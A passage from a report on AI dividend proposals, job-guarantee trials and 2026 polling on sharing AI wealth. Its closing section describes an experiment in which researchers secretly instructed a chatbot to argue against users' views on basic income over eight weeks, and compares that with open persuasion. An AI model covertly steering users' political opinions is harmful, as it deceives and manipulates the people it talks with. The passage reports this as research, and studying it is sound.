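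Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise. Employment increased by about 555 days per eligible worker over the programme, and some of the increase came from ordinary jobs and self-employment. Residents left short-term unemployment faster than people in a weighted combination of similar municipalities, which suggests they did not stop looking for work while they waited for a guaranteed job. Kasy and Lehner think the promise of a job may have kept them from becoming discouraged.

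Participants also had more structure in their day, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda counted these among the benefits of work besides pay. A cash payment does not provide them directly, though recipients in the German basic income trial reported better mental health and more purpose in life.

The programme cost the public about €220 a month per participant after savings on benefits, extra taxes and income from the work, while participants' incomes rose by €153. The net public cost was about €1.44 for each extra euro participants received, and the difference helped pay for the non-financial benefits. Kasy and Lehner, who helped evaluate the trial, favour such programmes. The trial covered only one municipality, and a national scheme would have to find useful work for far more people at once, which could displace private jobs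 even though the trial did not.

### What a condition gains and costs

A participation condition would have an uncertain effect on approval. Conditions had small and inconsistent effects in the choice experiments. Lehner's respondents preferred an offer of work to a basic income, but that does not show they would prefer a duty to work. A condition might help more in a campaign, where supporters could use it to answer the objection that the policy pays people to do nothing. But if that answer relied on strict checks, supporters would have to defend the checks too.

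The drawbacks of a participation condition are clearer. Someone who helps a neighbour informally or misses an appointment because of depression may lose the money, while a well-organised person who enrols in a course he never attends may keep it. A condition also binds people unequally, because the owner of a large block of AI shares would not need a public dividend and could ignore the condition attached to it. White's later book, *The Civic Minimum*, argues that a work requirement is fair only if it applies to all able-bodied people, rich and poor, according to a review by the Citizen's Income Trust.

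Both policies become harder to run as useful work disappears. Atkinson's condition could stay in law, because an unemployed person qualifies by being available for work even if there is none. But officials usually test availability by offering a job. Without jobs to offer, they would have to believe everyone who said they were willing to work, and the participation income would become unconditional in practice.

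A job guarantee would let the state keep testing whether people are willing to work, provided it created the jobs. Suppose a machine can do a task for €500 a month and the state pays a person €1,500 to do it instead. For the same money, the state could use the machine and give the person €1,000 and the month off. Some people would still choose the job for the routine and the contact with other people. It is doubtful that the job would also earn them respect, since their neighbours might know that a machine could do it for a third of the price.

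Some work may keep its value because a person does it. A lonely man may want a human visitor however good the machines are, and parents will still want time with their children. A participation income could keep paying for these kinds of care after officials could no longer find enough conventional posts for a job guarantee. However, care is also the hardest activity for officials to check without entering people's homes.

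A condition can also weaken the case for paying everyone a share of inherited wealth. A company does not require its shareholders to volunteer before it pays them a dividend. If a government demands useful activity in return for an AI dividend, voters may come to see the money as a wage, which would give them a reason to stop paying it when machines can do the same work more cheaply.

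## AI dividend proposals and what polls say about them

The main American proposals for an AI dividend would pay people without requiring work in return. They differ on where the money should come from, when payments should start and what justifies them.

| | Bernie Sanders | OpenAI | Alex Bores | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Half the shares of large AI companies | A public fund, with its first money still undecided | A tax on AI use, rights to buy AI shares, and tax reform | Permits to use computing power |
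| Who gets it | "Everyone in America" | Every citizen | Americans, once AI has displaced workers | Citizens |
| Main reason | AI rests on collective knowledge | Everyone should have a stake in growth | Insurance against job loss | AI has taken most jobs |
| Status in December 2026 | A bill that Congress has not passed | An idea for discussion | A campaign proposal from a losing candidate | Part of a published scenario |

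### Half the shares of AI companies

Sanders introduced his bill in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, which Schena (2026) defines as a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenue. The US government has no surplus, so Sanders would fill the fund with shares instead. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would pay a one-time tax of half its equity. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public would own part of only the AI business.

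Each year the fund would pay 5% of its market value to the Treasury. A release from the senator's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the fund at $7 trillion. At that value, the payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people if the Treasury distributed all of it. But the summary also lets the government spend the money on health care, education and housing, and sets no minimum for direct payments. Legislators would have to choose between direct payments and other spending, the same choice that shrank Alaska's dividend.

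Unlike Alaska's dividend, the payment would also depend on a single industry, and the bill's summary doesn't mention averaging over several years. If AI shares lost half their value, a $1,000 dividend would become $500 the next year. The release says the companies would bear any losses, "not the federal government", but households that had come to rely on the money would also lose income.

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that critics mainly object that the tax seizes private property, and that it would discourage investment and push AI development abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if it kept its American management or most of its shareholders, but investors could found new companies in other countries. A company whose AI sales grew from $199 million to $200 million would suddenly owe half its shares, so some owners would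 presumably try to keep sales below that threshold.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. Its members would have to promote public safety and workers' welfare as well as the fund's solvency, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But voting to delay a dangerous system might also reduce the dividend. Elizabeth Anderson expected this conflict when the public relies on income from what it owns.

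The bill's supporters also have not settled who would receive the dividend. The release says "everyone in America", the summary refers to the American people, and Roll Call (2026) describes dividends for taxpayers. Millions of immigrants, children and people who owe no tax fall into some of these groups but not others. As in the Spanish choice experiment, who qualifies could affect the plan's popularity more than the lack of a work requirement does.

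Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the two-year Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

### OpenAI's fund and the White House

Sanders says his idea is not original. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies he would tax, have both suggested public funds with stakes in AI.

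OpenAI's version is much vaguer than his. In the main passage, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". Governments and AI companies would decide together where the initial money came from. Since the source of the money mattered so much in the choice experiments, nobody knows how voters would judge a plan that leaves it open. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its own ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

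In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, and there was no sign that other AI companies had agreed to do the same. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, every American would get about $6 a year. Figures from Sanders's office imply about $100 a person if all the companies covered by his bill gave up 5% of their shares instead of half.

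President Donald Trump has also told reporters he is exploring federal stakes in AI companies, which he called a "partnership with the American people", as Saunders reports in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports giving the public a stake but prefers "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets at the start instead of taxing and paying out income later.

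Sanders, Trump and OpenAI can thus all favour public ownership while disagreeing about whether it should let people stop working, which is the part most likely to provoke resentment. A share that its owner cannot sell for decades would not let anyone stop working. The investment accounts that Congress created for newborn children in 2025 are a small example.

### Insurance against job loss

Bores's dividend would start only when employment, wages or productivity crossed set thresholds. He proposes three ways to fund it in his article on the plan. The first is a tax on tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of AI. AI companies could pass this tax on to their customers, so critics could argue that it would raise prices, as opponents of Oregon's measure did.

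The second source is a type of share option called a warrant. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and the government holds the right to buy some at $300. It gains nothing by using that right while the price is below $300, but if the price reaches $500, it gains $200 on each share. Investors give up little unless the company succeeds enormously, so it is harder for them to complain of seizure than under Sanders's plan. Bores expects such success to coincide with the replacement of workers. But AI could also replace workers without making its producers rich, for example if competition kept prices low. The warrants would then pay nothing just when people needed the money, though the token tax would still bring in revenue.

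The third source is the tax code. Companies can deduct what they spend on AI but pay extra tax when they hire people. Bores would shrink the deduction for AI investments that reduce work. Officials would have to decide which investments do that, and employers could dispute their decisions.

The money would fund direct payments, training, and government oversight of AI. Bores wants to secure the public's stake early because he thinks it will be much harder to demand one after the companies have captured the wealth.

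Bores lost the Democratic primary for his New York seat in June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Axios reports that several well-known candidates were running and that groups funded by AI billionaires had spent heavily to defeat him, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the dividend.

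Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would also tax tokens but would spend the money on jobs rather than cheques. His bill would tax an AI company's tokens or its revenue, whichever was higher, and the rate would rise if AI caused significant job losses, he says in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog. In The American Prospect he argues that most Americans want "to work hard at jobs worth doing", and takes Franklin Roosevelt's employment programmes as his model.

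### A million dollars each

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its main proposal is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, AI drives up unemployment by 2033, and the US government responds with a citizen's dividend that reaches $1 million a person by 2035, as Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports.

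Paying that sum to 340 million people once would take $340 trillion, more than ten times what the US economy produces in a year. The scenario assumes growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33. In the scenario, governments limit the expansion of AI by making companies trade permits for computing power, and the proceeds fund the dividend. These details come from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

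In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Most voters would then live without working, and anyone who resented them could easily lose a vote on the subject. The political danger would come earlier, when perhaps a third of adults had no work and the rest were still paying for much of what the state did.

### Polls on sharing the wealth

The most widely quoted poll on these plans comes from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The polling firm surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June 2026 about legislation that would require AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% among people randomly assigned a version of the question that did not name Sanders, and 64% among those assigned a version that did.

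| Support for the stock transfer | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

If about 845 people answered each version, the five-point difference in the top row is just small enough to be due to chance. The drop among Republicans is larger, though based on fewer people, and suggests that some voters judge the idea by who proposes it. A majority that depends on the sponsor's name may not last through a campaign.

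Verasight asked who should own the shares, not whether people who refuse to work should live on the proceeds. A respondent could want the public to own half of every AI company but want the fund to pay for hospitals rather than dividends. The Next Web adds that redistribution polls better in the abstract than when people hear about the trade-offs. Oregon's measure lost after a campaign about such trade-offs, and no pollster has tested Sanders's plan against similarly hostile arguments.

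Just Capital, a research organisation that studies how companies behave, asked about something closer to a universal payment. Its *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65% of respondents said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. Cash funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice of almost every group. The youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership, shares and retraining, perhaps because they have the most time to benefit from an asset that grows. Just Capital's announcement gives neither the sample size nor the full question, so these figures deserve less weight than Verasight's.

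Support looks much lower when people pick from a list. From 3 to 8 June 2026, Verasight showed 1,000 adults seven ideas and asked them to tick every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that taxing AI companies and data centres to pay all Americans a dividend came first, with 39.9% ticking it. Free retraining got 37.3%, close enough that the order could be due to chance.

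Respondents could tick as many options as they liked, but people tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would approve one at a time, so the 39.9% figure probably understates approval. It may still be more useful than the 69% figure to a politician deciding what to fight for, because it leaves out some people who would say yes to a dividend if asked but otherwise never think about it.

From the same list, 36.3% of American respondents selected easier access to unemployment benefits, for instance by dropping the requirement to have worked and earned before. That would help graduates who have not found work, whom contributory benefits exclude. These respondents were apparently willing to waive past contributions for people who wanted a job but could not find one.

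### Jobs or cash

Cash payments poll badly when pollsters offer work as the alternative. On 11 March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 people from online panels what the government should prioritise to protect Americans from job losses caused by AI. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* breaks down the answers by how people voted in 2024.

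| | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating good-paying jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Direct income support | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

The two main options were not equally generous, because the jobs were "good-paying" while the money was only meant to let people "meet their basic needs". Anyone who wanted the larger income would have chosen the job, whatever they thought about idleness. A fairer comparison would offer the same monthly sum with and without work.

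Even so, a preference for jobs is compatible with majority support for sharing AI wealth. Questions about sharing concern who should gain from AI, whereas Blue Rose asked how to protect people from losing their jobs. A voter can want AI companies to fund job creation, as Casar does. In the same survey, 49% preferred to fund a programme for displaced workers with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million.

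People can also approve of two policies but prefer one. Just Capital found 65% in favour of a direct benefit from AI wealth, and an earlier Verasight poll found 65% in favour of a federal job guarantee. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 approve of both, 15 want only the dividend, 15 want only the jobs and 20 want neither. If a pollster then asks them to choose one, and 40 of the 50 who like both pick jobs, the result is 55 for jobs and 25 for the dividend, even though nobody has changed their mind. Lehner's survey of unemployed Austrians found a similar overlap in support.

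A second Blue Rose survey found both opinions among the same respondents. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, describes it in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. The firm asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. The largest group thought every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, and even more people wanted the public to share in the profits. Yet respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. Fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to spend their time on whatever interested them, even among younger people and non-voters, who liked the idea most.

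The free-rider argument doesn't easily explain this. Respondents had to imagine a world with hardly any human labour to live off, so if resentment of free riders were the main reason for preferring jobs, the preference should have faded. Respondents may still have been thinking about the economy they know, which is hard to avoid in a survey. Or they may want work for reasons other than fairness, since most agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

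In a survey of 64 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project offered a similar choice between a society with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours and one with a guaranteed income in which work no longer mattered much. Respondents preferred guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%. They then voted on reasons that others had written. Around 60% agreed with reasons about purpose, stability and social connection, but reasons about idleness divided people sharply. In Indonesia, 75% agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 10% of Buddhist participants.

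Those who feared idleness mostly wrote about its effects on the idle and on society, such as drinking, boredom and violence. They seldom complained that recipients would be taking what others had earned. A person with such fears might oppose a dividend even if machines' output funded it, and would not care much whether the recipient had contributed in the past. Common-inheritance arguments address the complaint about unfairness but don't reassure someone who thinks free time harms people.

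Campaigners have started to mix the two approaches. One example script from Blue Rose promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, and health care with "no questions asked". It also promises that families will keep their homes "as long as you're willing to work". Many Americans similarly support both help with everyone's basic needs and work requirements. Blue Rose found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics, but its results do not show whether the work condition helped.

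### Wanting a job and wanting others to have one

Attachment to work and reciprocity could both lead someone to prefer a jobs programme to cash. The best evidence on attachment comes from Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (November 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs works, supported the research.

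Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs. A third valued the work itself, 26% the pay and benefits, 23% the company of other people and 17% the status. The proportions were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers. Nearly three-quarters therefore valued most something that a cash payment does not replace.

Despite that attachment, the typical worker who valued pay most would leave their job for a guaranteed income of 70% of their salary. The figure was 80% for those who valued the work itself and 60% for those who valued status. Jacobs suggests that the workers who valued status saw an opportunity, since 55% of them would go on to start a business, look for another job or do something similar.

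For someone who earns $50,000 a year, 70% is $35,000, while Sanders's first payment would be about $1,000. Judging by these answers, almost nobody would stop working for the dividends now before Congress, and the worry about paying people to be idle applies to much larger sums.

We cannot tell from the survey whether the preference for jobs expresses reciprocity, because Jacobs asked people about their own work. Attachment to work explains why someone would rather have a job than a cheque, while reciprocity concerns what he expects of others. Someone willing to quit in return for 70% of his salary might still be angry if a neighbour did the same.

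Most workers in Jacobs's survey said they would quit if a guaranteed income fully replaced their pay, yet in other surveys most people asked to choose between jobs and cash chose jobs. Some respondents may hold a double standard, believing that others have a duty to work that they would gladly escape themselves. They may also doubt that any government would pay them their full salary, which would make a job the safer choice. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

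Attachment to work and concern for reciprocity are also hard to separate within one person. Jacobs counts a sense of contributing to society as part of valuing the work itself, and people who take pride in contributing may well expect it of others. A better test would ask respondents whether they would accept a guaranteed job, and then whether other people should be able to receive a dividend without a job. Someone who was attached to work but cared little about reciprocity could answer yes to both.

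Among British respondents, the workers who valued pay most were the strongest supporters of redistribution. Across all four countries, those who valued pay most were also the most likely to choose leisure or travel if they no longer needed a job. Opponents of a dividend might therefore use some of its most reliable supporters as their best examples of people who would choose leisure over work.

Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would accept slightly less money than others to give them up. This may be because pessimistic people expect less from their careers. But if the threat of automation weakens people's attachment to their jobs, the preference for jobs over cash could shrink as AI takes over more tasks, and the polls of 2026 would be a poor guide to opinion ten years later.

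### Why people say AI wealth should be shared

The Collective Intelligence Project also asked its respondents why society should share the benefits of AI.

| Reason | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| AI rests on shared human knowledge | 46% |
| Compensation for lost jobs | 32% |
| Companies trained AI on people's personal data without consent | 13% |

The most popular reason resembles the common-inheritance argument and Sanders's language about the "collective knowledge of humanity". The second is Bores's insurance argument. James Talarico's demand for "royalty checks" is closest to the third, but that option mentioned personal data, which brings to mind private messages and photographs. A novelist who wants payment for her books might not have recognised her case in it.

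The order differed in some regions. Job loss led by 41% to 39% in Europe, and 50% chose it in the Middle East and North Africa. These regional figures are based on few people, since the survey averaged 16 respondents per country. The sample was also young and online, and the organisation says the survey is not a nationally representative poll.

The Collective Intelligence Project argues that the reason for a dividend should shape the policy. Compensation for lost jobs leads to temporary help for the people AI has harmed, whereas a shared inheritance gives everyone a lasting claim. Respondents as a group did not apply this distinction consistently. When money was short, 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would begin with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. These preferences fit poorly with the inheritance argument, since an heir's share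 does not depend on need. People who justify a dividend by appealing to common knowledge may mean only that the money is available for good causes. A universal dividend would then be as open as Alaska's to the objection that it pays millionaires.

Respondents also selected these reasons when asked for one, and the reasons may not affect their support. Someone could pick shared knowledge from a list because it sounds the most high-minded, and support a dividend just as much without hearing that argument. To find out whether the reason changes support, researchers would have to describe the same dividend to everyone and randomly vary only the justification.

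In the closest experiments, Vesely and Amaris varied the cause of inequality, Ashok and Huber varied the form of a benefit, and Verasight varied the politician's name. None of them tested whether the argument "you helped to build it" would win more votes for an AI dividend than "you may need it".

### How easily opinions change

Opinions about basic income can change a lot in a single conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used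 the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

The researchers asked three questions to measure opinion. One was about a payment of roughly $1,500 a month to all adult citizens, "whether or not they work". Few polls on AI dividends are this explicit about the lack of a work requirement.

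Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the $1,500 question, the covert argument would have shifted the vote towards the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, and the experiment counted movement in either direction, so the result does not mean that a chatbot could add 21 points to national support.

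Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Despite features added to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. People whose conversations offered more chances to raise it heard more of the arguments but did not change their minds more. A sentence or two in passing evidently influences people much less than a conversation devoted to the question.

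Supporters were also easier to sway than opponents. About 60% of the covert group had supported basic income at the start and 33% had opposed it, in a sample that was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a majority of 60% to 33% for an unconditional payment is less secure than a poll suggests, because the same amount of argument moves supporters more than opponents.

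Ordinary campaigns seldom get this kind of attention. The Swiss campaign barely moved opinion on basic income, and that outcome looks more like the covert result than the open one. A proposal to cut or abolish a dividend that people already received might hold their attention longer, because they could each lose money.

Nobody knows whether the effect of the open conversation lasted. The researchers planned to question people again four weeks later but cancelled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same platform, about 60% of a chatbot's effect on opinions of social media remained after three weeks. The researchers also did not restrict the chatbot's arguments in the open conversation. Researchers could measure how much of the change in opinion comes from resentment of free riders by repeating that conversation with one group hearing only about cost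 and another only about people who choose not to work.
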